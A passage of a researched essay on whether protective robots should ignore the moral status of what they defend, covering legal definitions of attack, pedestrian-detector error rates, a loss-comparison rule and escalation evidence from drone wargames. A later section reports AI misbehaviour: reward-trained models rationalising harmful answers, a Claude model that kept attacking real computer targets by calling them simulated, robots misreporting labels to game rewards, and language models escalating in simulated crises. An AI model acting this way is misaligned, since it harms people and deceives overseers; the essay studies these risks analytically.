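A designer could try to avoid all this by having the robot look at what people do. It might intervene when somebody holds a weapon, moves quickly towards a target, and the target resists or runs away. Bystanders often rely on such signs. A rule based on them ignores the victim's moral status, and it would work when the man attacks the child or the dog.

Judging by outward signs fails in many other cases because the signs depend on what the victim can do and what the attacker is trying to do. A sleeping child neither resists nor flees, and a poisoner can be slow and gentle. A toddler may fight a nurse giving her a vaccine. A humanoid robot may back away from its own technician because its software avoids collisions. Worst of all, a man might smash a car window on a hot day to get a baby out. He has a weapon and is in a hurry, but a robot that stopped him might kill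 the baby.

Human rescuers misread conduct too. Quimbee's brief of *People v. Young* (1962) describes how Young saw two middle-aged men beating an 18-year-old on a pavement and attacked them to save him. The men were plain-clothes detectives trying to arrest the boy for disorderly conduct, and he was resisting. The New York Court of Appeals held that a person's right to defend somebody else should ordinarily be no greater than the other person's right of self-defence. Since the arrest was lawful, nobody was committing an offence against the boy. Young's reasonable mistake of fact did not excuse the assault (Knoll, 1962, *Criminal Law And Procedure*).

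The Model Penal Code is more lenient towards rescuers like Young because their liability under it depends on what they believed. But everyone in the case was human, so information about moral status would not have prevented the mistake. Young needed to know that the men were police officers. Part of the difficulty in recognising an attack is therefore knowing who has the authority to use force, and a status-sensitive robot would face that difficulty too.

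Rules that seem to be about conduct often mention the victim. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, used AI models to write rules for robots from pictures and imagined accidents. One rule forbids a robot to point a running chainsaw at "any living being", and another forbids it to swing its arm at high speed near a person. Their test questions include a picture with two instructions, to place paper under an object and to place a finger under it. The movements are nearly the same, but only the second is dangerous. These rules govern a robot's own actions, but a guard judging other people's movements would also need to know who or what those movements affect.

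### Registers of owners and consent

If watching the man is not enough, the robot could look up whether he has permission. Number plates already link cars to their registered keepers. A wider register could record who owns each dog, which patients have agreed to which operations and which machines a technician may switch off. The robot would check whether the person is currently allowed to do this to the target, and would leave the owner of the scrap car alone.

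The robot could use such a register without any theory of moral status, but the register's designers would need one to decide whose consent to accept. Under the Model Penal Code, as quoted in Studies De Jure's *5.6 consent*, consent is ineffective if it was obtained by force or deception, or if the person is plainly unable to judge reasonably because of youth, mental illness or intoxication. A register that accepted every recorded "yes" would treat a drunk man's agreement to lose his arm as valid. If it let owners consent for whatever they owned, its designers would also have to decide what people can own.

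The robot also needs a default for unrecorded acts. If it forbids them all, it will block a paramedic who cuts open an unconscious stranger's airway. If it permits them all, it will let the man beat a stray dog to death. A designer would presumably want it to protect an unlisted child and ignore an unlisted cardboard box, so even the default depends on what the victim is.

Exempting whole places is no better. If a company switched off the guard's protective functions inside a slaughterhouse, the guard would do nothing if one worker attacked another with a knife. If the exemption covered only cattle, the guard would have to distinguish cattle from workers.

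A register therefore moves the judgement about status from the robot to the people who compile it. This is still useful, because people can take their time over the entries, argue about them and correct them, while a robot in a car park may have half a second to decide. But the robot must also apply what it finds in the register. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tests software agents on harmless-looking requests that can have risky consequences. In about 40 to 50 per cent of each model's failures, the agent had retrieved the relevant limit on what it was allowed to do but did not apply it. When a limit was only implicit, agents mostly failed to recognise it, even though they had all the information they needed. These were digital tasks, and a simple permission check might be more reliable, but a guard robot that finds a surgeon's authorisation and fails to apply it could still stop an operation the patient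 needs.

An agent that defends any self-maintaining system will see a technician who cuts a machine's power as an attacker. An agent that protects machines therefore needs an exception for authorised shutdown, including its own.

### Borrowing the law's definition

As a shortcut, a commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* proposes building systems that enforce the boundaries the law already protects. Lawmakers have had to define an attack too. The Model Penal Code, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code section 3.04*, allows force in self-defence only against "unlawful force". A jury instruction from the New Jersey Courts defines this as force used against a person without their consent, in a way that amounts to a civil wrong or a crime.

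This definition excludes the surgeon and the detectives without a list of exceptions, because consent and legality are part of what "unlawful force" means. But it covers only force against persons. For property, according to vLex's *§ 20.05 Model Penal Code*, the defender must believe that the interference is unlawful, that mild force is immediately necessary, and that the property is in the possession of the defender or someone the defender acts for. A robot would therefore have to know whether the victim was a person or a thing to choose the right definition. If the victim was a car, the robot would also have to know whether it was acting for whoever possessed the car.

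Consent does not settle every case between persons either. Under the Delaware statute in FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 11. Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 471*, agreeing to death or serious bodily harm does not count as consent, so a patient's signature alone would not make an amputation lawful force. The amputation is presumably lawful because a proper operation is not a crime or a civil wrong, so the robot would have to recognise a proper operation as well as a signature.

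The commenter who proposed using the law also lists cases in which people disagree about boundaries: when a fetus gets its own, whether euthanasia is always a violation, and how much of a toxin you may give somebody, considering that they already inhale the carbon dioxide you breathe out. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman suggests leaving unclear cases to something like a court of humans, AIs or humans with AI assistance. That might suit a watchman that sees an invasion coming weeks ahead. A security robot could use only the court's past decisions, because it could not wait for a new one.

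With this approach, the robot uses a legal definition of attack that already takes the victim's status into account. This has a clear advantage over a definition invented by the company that deploys the robot, because the law is public and citizens can campaign to change it. But the company also adopts the law's faults, including its classification of dogs as property, like cars.

### One undefined word

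An agent told to "stop attacks on anyone or anything" needs to know about ownership, consent, authority and the victim's interests to decide what counts as an attack, and the instruction leaves all of these out. The instruction is much shorter than a ranking of humans, animals and machines, but its length is a poor guide to how much judgement it requires. AI researchers call the task of stating what we want from a system value specification, and a common mistake is to simplify the stated goal by leaving the difficult part in an undefined word.

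Sermanet and colleagues note that a robot strictly obeying Asimov's First Law, which forbids injuring humans, might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. Their software has a language model generate a situation in which a rule fails, amend the rule to deal with it, and repeat until it finds no more. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm, which permits the surgery but leaves the robot to decide what counts as harm and how to compare one harm with another. The researchers found that rules tended to become general and wordy after ten rounds of amendment.

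The best reply is that a modern AI model doesn't need a definition of "attack", because it has learned from human writing how people use the word. It can probably tell surgery from a stabbing. Sermanet and colleagues found that their best generated rules led to the same verdict as human judges on 84.3 per cent of test questions. They mostly used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old, so current models would probably do better.

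But a model that has learned the word "attack" from people has also learned which beings they think can be attacked. Most people would not say that a farmer attacks a cow by slaughtering it, but they would call it an attack if the victim were a child. The model's trigger would depend on the victim's moral status, even if its designers had called it blind, and the criteria for status it had learned would be harder to inspect than a register or a statute. Designers could test for this by showing the model pairs of scenes that differ only in the victim and checking whether its verdict changes.

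## When does ignoring status prevent more errors than it causes?

A guard that never classifies the entities it defends cannot misclassify them. This robustness is the main practical reason to prefer a status-blind design, and it does not depend on whether dogs or robots matter morally. If a man with a bar attacks a child in a grey coat and the guard mistakes her for a heap of rubbish, a status-sensitive design may fail to defend her, while a status-blind one defends her anyway.

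But an agent that ignores moral status also defends actual rubbish as if it were a child. Whether it does less damage overall than an agent that checks status depends on how often classifiers fail and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of the last seconds before the crash.

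The software could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and it used the label to predict where the object would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would continue along its lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using its record of where the object had been.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
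|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

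The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian as she crossed the road, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

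Within the limits Uber had set on braking, the car needed about 41 metres to stop, which it covered in about 2.1 seconds. By this rough calculation, the software had about three and a half seconds after first detecting her in which it could have started to brake and still stopped in time, and the relabelling used up that time. The software only had to detect that something was crossing the road and predict that it would probably keep going, without identifying her as a person. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the label changes.

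The crash supports the robustness claim, but the software misjudged where Herzberg was going, not how much she mattered. Better classification might also have saved her. Volvo had fitted the car with an emergency braking system that could recognise pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, but Uber's system switched it off whenever it was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone.

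### How often detectors miss people

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images. On average, the detectors missed 23.75 per cent of adults and 43.89 per cent of children. At night they missed 37.72 per cent of adults and 63.20 per cent of children, although the night figure for children is based on only about 70 of them. One of the best detectors missed 5.24 per cent of adults but 26.06 per cent of children. This is probably because children are smaller and take up less of the image.

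*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the leading detectors of the time were clearly worse at finding children. According to *LTV-YOLO* (2026), detectors still generalise poorly to children and adolescents, and traditional datasets do not record pedestrians' ages.

The evidence on skin tone has changed more. Planetizen's *Study: Self-Driving Cars Have Trouble Detecting People of Color* described 2019 research in which detection was five percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned people. An early version of a paper by Li and colleagues reported a gap of 7.52 points, but in the published version the detectors missed 30.15 per cent of light-skinned people and 29.71 per cent of dark-skinned people. The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* traced the change and suggests that a better image setup removed the gap. Face detection is a different task,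 and *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) notes that earlier studies consistently found dark-skinned people at a disadvantage. A guard that had to detect a face before it recognised a person might therefore protect dark-skinned people less well.

A detector's miss rate depends on the confidence threshold its designers set for reporting a person. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians. Depending on the threshold, one detector missed between 7 and 61 per cent of them, and another between 1 and 11 per cent. Lowering the threshold finds more people but also mistakes more things for people. Hidden legs raised the miss rate more than a hidden head or upper body, which puts people standing between parked cars at particular risk.

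Detectors also report people who are not there. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) examined 4,400 images that contained no person. For three detectors, 63 to 79 per cent of the false "persons" overlapped people's belongings, compared with about 6 per cent for a fourth.

These numbers do not apply directly to the car park. Many come from single images taken from cars, while a robot a few metres away would get a larger view and many chances to look. The miss rates also include people the detector missed entirely, and ignoring status does not help there because, as *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) points out, a stopping rule cannot react to a person the detector never sees. Ignoring status helps when the guard detects something but misclassifies it, as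 in Tempe. A guard could react to the man's swing without detecting a victim, but it would then also tackle people practising golf.

A model can also recognise a person correctly and still treat them worse. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, gave language models written traffic scenes and changed only the details about the pedestrian. A small model, Qwen-3, chose to stop 92 per cent of the time when the text did not mention gender, 61 per cent when the pedestrian was female and 10 per cent when the pedestrian was paralysed. The much larger GPT-4o nearly always stopped, with only small differences between groups. On average, the models stopped more often without these details, though Mistral stopped less often when the text left out gender.

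This is good evidence for ignoring differences in status among humans. A designer can do this by removing details such as gender and disability before the model decides, and the guard can still distinguish a child from a car.

### A rule for comparing the mistakes

Suppose a guard must either use person-level force, such as throwing the man onto the concrete, or do nothing. The blind guard throws him whatever he is attacking. The status-sensitive guard throws him only if its classifier reports that the victim is a person. Five quantities determine which does better:

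- p is the chance that the victim is a person.
- m is the rate at which the classifier misses persons.
- f is the rate at which it takes things for persons.
- U is the loss from leaving a person undefended.
- O is the loss from using person-level force for a thing.

The blind guard goes wrong only when the victim is a thing, so its expected loss per attack is (1 − p)O. The status-sensitive guard leaves some people undefended and uses too much force for some things, so it loses pmU + (1 − p)fO. Blindness wins when the first loss is smaller than the second. Subtracting (1 − p)fO from both sides leaves (1 − p)(1 − f)O < pmU, and dividing gives:

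O/U < pm / [(1 − p)(1 − f)]

The right-hand side is the odds that a victim labelled "thing" is really a person. Take 1,000 attacks, half of them on people, and a classifier that is wrong 5 per cent of the time in both directions. It labels 25 people and 475 things as things, so the odds are 25 to 475, or about 0.05. Blindness is better only if leaving those 25 people undefended would be worse than using person-level force to defend those 475 things.

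Suppose an undefended person always suffers a fractured skull, and being thrown fractures the attacker's skull one time in ten. If both fractures count equally, O/U is 0.1. Someone who thinks the attacker's injury counts for less because he chose to attack would use a lower ratio. The table gives the losses for O/U = 0.1, with f fixed at 0.05 and the loss from leaving one person undefended counted as 1.

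| Case | p | m | Blindness wins if O/U is below | Blind guard's loss per 1,000 attacks | Status-sensitive guard's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50 | 27.5 |
| Disguised victims | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 50 | 252.5 |
| Disguised victims and decoys | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 90 | 54.5 |

### Disguises and decoys

The status-sensitive guard fails in the disguise case because it abandons half of the people under attack. Someone could throw a blanket over a victim, and *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that special clothing can hide people from detectors despite several defences. The guard may also fail without any deception, since the eight detectors tested by Li and colleagues missed children nearly as often as the disguise case assumes, although a guard that ignores status would also fail to see some of those children.

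Decoys have the opposite effect. In the last row, people attack nine things for every person, perhaps because pranksters have learned that hitting a cardboard box makes a robot intervene. The blind guard throws every prankster onto the concrete. The status-sensitive guard ignores most of them because these decoys do not fool its classifier, though a lifelike dummy with a recorded scream might. If such dummies raised f to 0.5, the threshold would rise from 0.06 to 0.11, and blindness would narrowly win again at a ratio of 0.1, because the status-sensitive guard would make half of the blind guard's mistakes as well as its own.

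Location affects p in the same way. With the classifier from the first case, the threshold is about 5 in a nursery where 99 per cent of victims are people, and about 0.0005 in a scrapyard where 1 per cent are. A company that installed the same blind guard in both places would be taking very different risks.

Ignoring moral status works best when the protective response is nearly harmless. If shouting at a man who is breaking up his own car does a thousandth as much harm as leaving a person undefended, ignoring status is the better policy in all three cases. For the same reason, a light curtain can stop a press even when only a broom has crossed it. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* mentions an earlier laboratory study of one participant in which the system missed no dangers but raised false alarms in 65 per cent of frames.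 That many false alarms would be tiresome if the robot only stopped, but intolerable if it threw people.

People's judgements of AI mistakes may also depend on how much harm a false alarm does. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants judged missed persons more harshly than false alarms, possibly because a false alarm seems less dangerous on a railway. They might judge differently if each false alarm put somebody in hospital. With lethal force, O/U could be close to 1, and ignoring status would then be the worse policy in all three cases.

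A blind guard can also be gentle, meaning that it never uses person-level force. It leaves everyone who needs such force undefended, so it loses pU. It beats the status-sensitive guard only when O/U is above p(1 − m)/[(1 − p)f], which is 19 in the first case but about 1.1 in the last. If disguises and decoys are both common, and wrongly injuring an attacker is even slightly worse than leaving a person undefended, the guard should not injure anyone.

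### When to ignore the label

Doctors face a similar choice between treating everybody and treating only the patients whom a test picks out. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) describe a measure that puts the benefits and harms of treatment on one scale using an exchange rate, much as O/U does here. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* applies it to a model that predicts heart disease and strokes. Treating everybody did more good than harm only if doctors were willing to treat at a risk threshold below about 15 per cent, roughly the share of patients who fell ill. Using the model did better than treating everybody at all thresholds from 5 to about 38 per cent.

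The comparison with medicine exposes a weakness in the robustness claim. A guard that knew its classifier's true error rates could never do worse on average than a blind one, because it could ignore the label whenever the odds favoured doing so. In the disguise case, about a third of the victims labelled "thing" are people. A guard that knew this would defend every victim with that label, and would lose no more than the blind guard. The status-sensitive guard in the table does badly because it trusts the label without allowing for deception.

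The case for blindness depends on the guard lacking an accurate estimate of its own error rate. Guards often lack one, because successful disguises go unnoticed and error rates measured in daylight do not hold at night. But another possible remedy is to have the guard assume a high miss rate in conditions its designers have not tested.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes a choice between full force and nothing, but a robot can use less force, such as gripping an attacker's wrist. Suppose a hold stops four attacks in five and injures nobody. Using only this hold on every attacker would give losses of 100, 100 and 20 in the three cases. When decoys are present, this is better than either guard in the table. If the robot tried the hold first, and threw the attacker only if the hold failed and the classifier reported a person, the losses would be 5.5, 50.5 and 10.9. These losses are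 close to those of the capped design. They are also far lower than the blind guard's, except in the disguise case, where the two are about equal.

Adding animals as a third class gives the classifier six ways to mistake one class for another, instead of two. An agent that mistakes a dog for a person will use too much force, at least under current law, and one that mistakes a dog for a bag will let it be beaten. The designer would also have to decide how bad it is to leave a dog undefended, and a better camera would not remove the doubt about who matters.

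The rule also simplifies by using average error rates, although errors tend to cluster. If each look at a child had an independent 50 per cent chance of missing her, all ten looks would miss her about one time in a thousand. But a coat that hides her from the camera once will probably hide her all ten times, and it will hide her from every robot with the same software. A guard that rarely misses adults could also have a good overall record while regularly missing children, who are least able to defend themselves.

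Finally, attackers adapt. Cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests, have long faced this kind of defence. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* found that the warblers rejected most eggs that looked unlike their own but accepted every egg from another warbler. They may do this because throwing out their own egg by mistake would harm them more than accepting a stranger's. A cuckoo can exploit this caution by laying an egg that looks enough like a warbler's.

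Fork-tailed drongos have a better defence. Each female's eggs look different from other females' eggs, and *When perfection isn't enough* (2023) found that this variety, together with a readiness to reject odd eggs, is highly effective against near-perfect mimicry by African cuckoos. A company cannot give every child a distinctive mark, but it can avoid relying on one test that an attacker can study and copy. It could also check for body heat or a voice, which a disguise that fools a camera may not hide.

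### How training can corrupt the label

Even without an attacker, the robot's training can make its labels unreliable. Suppose a company rewards its robots for every attack they stop and penalises them for injuring anyone when no person was in danger. If the company relies on the robot's own report to judge whether a person was in danger, a robot can use more force without penalty by reporting a "possible child" in every heap of rubbish. If the company instead penalises robots for leaving people undefended, a robot can avoid the penalty by reporting that a child was a heap of rubbish. Training can produce either result without anyone intending it, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward or avoids a penalty.

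*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) shows something similar in language models. The researchers trained a small OpenAI model to follow a short constitution, which included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests in a particular format. By the end of training, it answered about as many harmful requests as a version that had never learned the constitution.

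The constitution still affected the model's reasoning. Before 92 per cent of its harmful answers, the model wrote that its rules did not apply, for example because a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". The comparison model did so before only 34 per cent of its harmful answers. When the researchers also rewarded obedience to the constitution on some other requests, the model changed more slowly but still gave harmful answers to 65 per cent of test requests. Reminding it of the constitution did not restore its earlier refusals.

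Khursheed and colleagues also mention an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real computer targets, arguing that they were simulated. If the targets were simulated, the rule against attacking real targets would not protect them, so the model could keep attacking without rejecting the rule. A guard under similar pressure might keep its rule about defending people but become steadily harder to convince that anything was a person.

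In these experiments, the researchers studied written answers and chose rewards that opposed the rules, so the results do not show how fast a camera's labels would drift in an ordinary security company. A blind design would remove the label "person" but keep the label "attack", which would be under the same pressure from rewards. For example, a robot rewarded for each attack it stopped could learn to treat mechanics as vandals.

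A company can reduce the risk by training the classifier separately, on pictures that people have labelled, and keeping it fixed while the robot learns how to act. People reviewing the footage, not the robot, should decide whether there was a person to defend. The robot could still learn to approach from angles at which the classifier tends to give the convenient answer, so the company would need to keep testing the whole robot on new scenes.

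## Does defending machines like people make conflicts escalate?

In the examples so far, the man in the car park has acted alone, and the fight has ended when the protective robot stopped him or gave up. Real conflicts often continue. If the protector fractures his skull to save a humanoid robot, his friends may come back the next night with petrol. A conflict escalates when successive responses increase its intensity or scope, and a protector that defends machines as forcefully as people might cause more escalation.

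The best evidence comes from armed forces, which lose both drones and crewed aircraft to their rivals. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. According to the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), Russia responded by bombarding Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, attacking a Turkish supply convoy, sending warships to the Mediterranean and announcing sanctions.

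### The same shootdown, with and without a crew

The two incidents differed in more than the presence of a pilot, so Lin-Greenberg designed wargames that varied only that. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes seven games with 28 people who had military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or with drones. He ran the games at Harvard and an MIT laboratory in autumn 2017 (*Game of Drones*, 2019).

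Each team of three to five people played a planning cell at a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to the same event. A fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance plane with a missile over the territory of an American ally, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams learned that the plane was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard were dead.

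All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. An army colonel on one of these teams said, "The gloves are off." None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a strike. Members of one joked about sending Katunia a bill and concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force.

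The sample was only seven teams, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams would have recommended strikes anyway, all three would have been in the crewed group by chance only one time in 35.

Lin-Greenberg calls the pattern "remote-controlled restraint". Losing a drone harms a state less than losing a crew, so its leaders see less need to destroy the weapons responsible. They are also less angry, so they are less willing to take risks for revenge. The teams mostly discussed how to prevent further attacks, though those that had lost a crew used angrier language. The drone teams still worried that doing nothing would encourage Katunia, and they looked for a response that would deter it without starting a war.

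### When the pilot survives

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US officers about a similar scenario, and they too favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone. His dissertation breaks down the answers of 78 officers and 1,609 members of the public. Respondents could choose to do nothing, protest, impose sanctions, make a show of force or launch a limited airstrike. The table gives the share who chose a show of force or an airstrike.

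| Result of the attack | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot killed | 81% | 47% |
| Pilot captured | 68% | 50% |
| Pilot rescued | 53% | 36% |
| Drone destroyed | 37% | 20% |

The officers' figures are rough because each group had only about 20 officers, but the public groups had about 400 people each. Even when US forces rescued the pilot and the only lasting loss was the aircraft, more people wanted a military response than after the loss of a drone. Lin-Greenberg suggests that officers may see an attack on a crewed aircraft as proof that the rival is willing to kill, though the higher price of many crewed aircraft might also matter. If he is right about willingness to kill, people respond to what an attack puts at risk as well as to the damage it does. A guard must also respond to the risk, because it has to act before the blow lands.

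*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found a similar gap. Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald (2017) asked 259 Americans, recruited online, about a territorial dispute in which the other country had shot down an aircraft from their own. Their military proposed shooting down the next military plane the other country sent into the area, crewed or not. Only 23 per cent approved when the aircraft they had lost was a drone, compared with 64 per cent when it was crewed.

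A separate group of 656 people, many with military or drone experience, answered similarly. Among 263 people in India, however, the difference was not statistically significant, and support for escalating after losing a drone was much higher than among the Americans. CNAS suggests that long experience of clashes with Pakistan may explain this. People used to border conflict may therefore be less restrained when a machine is lost.

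### The strike that Trump called off

In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump wrote on Twitter the next day that he had called off strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due. He said a general had told him that about 150 people would die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. According to Lin-Greenberg, he also said that "we had nobody in the drone" and that a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of the strikes.

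A president's public explanation may leave out other motives, and a death does not always lead to a strike. When North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 Americans, the United States mobilised a large force but did not attack. Still, Trump's stated reason closely resembles the legal rule of proportionality. He compared the deaths expected from a strike with what Iran had destroyed, and he could do so only because he knew the aircraft had no one aboard.

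### What a blind protector would remove

A status-blind protector with a single force ceiling could not make Trump's comparison, so it would be as ready to kill for an unmanned drone as for a crew. The capped design would avoid this problem.

The difference can grow with each exchange. If every attack has a one-in-four chance of provoking another, an incident involves about 1.3 attacks on average, including the first. If the chance is two in three, the average is three. Many conflicts end after the first attack, when ending them is easiest, because people are willing to accept the loss of a machine.

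The risk of escalation is greater when several protectors are present. Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a cleaning robot, and a guard that is blind to moral status responds as if someone had attacked a person. It disables the delivery robot. A second blind guard, which belongs to the delivery robot's owner, then attacks the first. A human supervisor might tell them to stop because these are only machines, but that gives the guards no reason to stop, since they treat damage to a robot as seriously as injury to a person.

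These studies are only loosely comparable to the car park case. They concern human decisions in crises between states. The officers were choosing how to retaliate after an attack, whereas a guard tries to stop an attack and has no reason to continue once it ends. The officers were also responding as the owners of the lost aircraft, but in the car park the injured man's friends are more likely to escalate than the damaged robot's owner. None of these studies tested how people react when a machine injures someone to protect another machine.

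Losing a Predator is also easier to accept than losing some other machines. Nobody on the teams had lived with one or given it a name. A family that loved its household robot might react to an attack on it more as the widower James would if someone attacked his dog. The studies give designers good reason to worry about a guard that defends machines like people, but they can't be used to predict how often it would start a larger fight.

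### Does restraint make machines an easy target?

People who expect little retaliation for destroying a machine may be more willing to destroy one. In another experiment, Lin-Greenberg asked officers how they would respond to an armed enemy aircraft approaching a base. Half learned that it was a crewed Su-25 jet and half that it was a Shahed 129 drone. In both cases the aircraft flew the same path and was silent on the radio. Ten per cent of the first group would have shot down the jet, compared with 51 per cent of the second group for the drone. In the CNAS survey, 45 per cent of the Americans approved of shooting down a crewed aircraft over disputed territory, and 72 per cent approved if it was a drone.

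Governments behave similarly. Dizikes (2025), in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, notes that NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones in their territory, but when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down. The article is about *The Remote Revolution* (2025), in which Lin-Greenberg argues that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning the steps from diplomatic protest to all-out war. The new rungs are near the bottom, where states can challenge each other without killing anyone. Lin-Greenberg also warns that leaders may start more confrontations because drones lower the risk.

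In a critical note on the book, Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg never combines "more frequent" and "less escalatory" into a verdict on overall violence. A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose states acted as the Americans in the CNAS survey wanted:

- If a state sent 100 drones into disputed territory, its rival would shoot down 72, and 23 per cent of those losses would lead to retaliation, which makes about 17 cases.
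- If it sent 100 crewed aircraft, its rival would shoot down 45, and 64 per cent of those losses would lead to retaliation, which makes about 29 cases.

On these figures, using drones reduces retaliation unless states send at least 75% more drones than they would have sent crewed aircraft. But if the rival is as ready to shoot as Lin-Greenberg's officers were, drones would lead to more retaliation, with about 12 cases compared to 7 for crewed aircraft. Neither result is a forecast, because people who approve of firing in a survey may not decide to fire in a real conflict. Still, if states show restraint when their drones are attacked, rivals could attack more often, and those extra attacks could outweigh the benefit of restraint.

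Defenders of status-blind design have a serious reply, which is that it could deter attacks. If a guard defended machines exactly as it defended people, nobody would gain by choosing a machine as the target. The rule would be easy for vandals to learn. The threat would also be credible, because a robot can carry out a response that a human guard would find absurd. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because humans have less control over them.

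A response can be predictable without being severe. A guard could respond to every vandal by warning him, blocking him, filming his face and sending a bill to his address, and vandals could learn that rule as easily as a harsher one. Harsher treatment would have to deter enough additional attacks to justify the injuries it caused.

Suppose 100 people are tempted to smash a robot. A guard that always responds mildly deters 50 of them, and a guard that throws attackers onto the concrete deters 90. The harsher guard prevents 40 more attacks, but it throws the remaining ten people, and if the risk of a fractured skull is one in ten, one of them suffers one. If the machines feel nothing and their owners are insured, preventing those attacks does not justify that injury. The harm also falls mainly on people whom threats do not deter, such as the very drunk and the deluded.

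A threat that nobody can withdraw is also dangerous when it fails to deter. American military power did not stop Iran from shooting down the Global Hawk, but Trump was still able to call off the retaliatory strike ten minutes beforehand. An automated protector committed to answering every loss as if people had died would have carried out the strike.

### Protection can embolden the protected

People who are guaranteed protection also tend to take more risks, because someone else will bear part of any loss. This problem is known as moral hazard, a term Lin-Greenberg uses for the effect of cheap drones on leaders. At present, drones have the disadvantage that hardly anyone will go to war over one. A protector blind to moral status would remove that disadvantage, because it would defend a drone as it would a person, and drones would still be cheap.

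A company in a labour dispute could then send a cheap robot to push through a picket line, knowing that a guard would throw anyone who pushed back. The robot would work as a tripwire, as American troops in West Berlin did during the Cold War. The United States kept them there partly because a Soviet attack would have killed Americans and made it very hard for the country to stay out of the war. That commitment was believable because the United States had put its own people at risk, whereas the company would get similar backing by risking a machine it could replace within a week.

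The guard could refuse to defend anyone who had provoked the attack, but it would then have to work out who started the quarrel, which human witnesses often get wrong. It could instead protect both sides, as davidad's night watchman would, so that nobody could use it as a weapon. If the guard could use only limited force to defend machines, the company would gain little by sending the robot, because the guard would at most hold a picketer.

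How much a guard would embolden owners is uncertain, because Lin-Greenberg studied states that risk their own drones, not owners who rely on somebody else's guard. The problem would probably be small in a car park where few people know the guard's rules, and larger wherever companies or political groups could use those rules in their planning.

### Language models in simulated crises

An AI protector might escalate a conflict even if its owners would not. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models, now long out of date, play the leaders of eight countries. All five escalated at the start, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree in any scenario.

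Payne had three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, including threats, so severe threats were a poor deterrent. But predictable restraint failed too. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, its opponents learned to rely on this, and it lost every game against the other two models.

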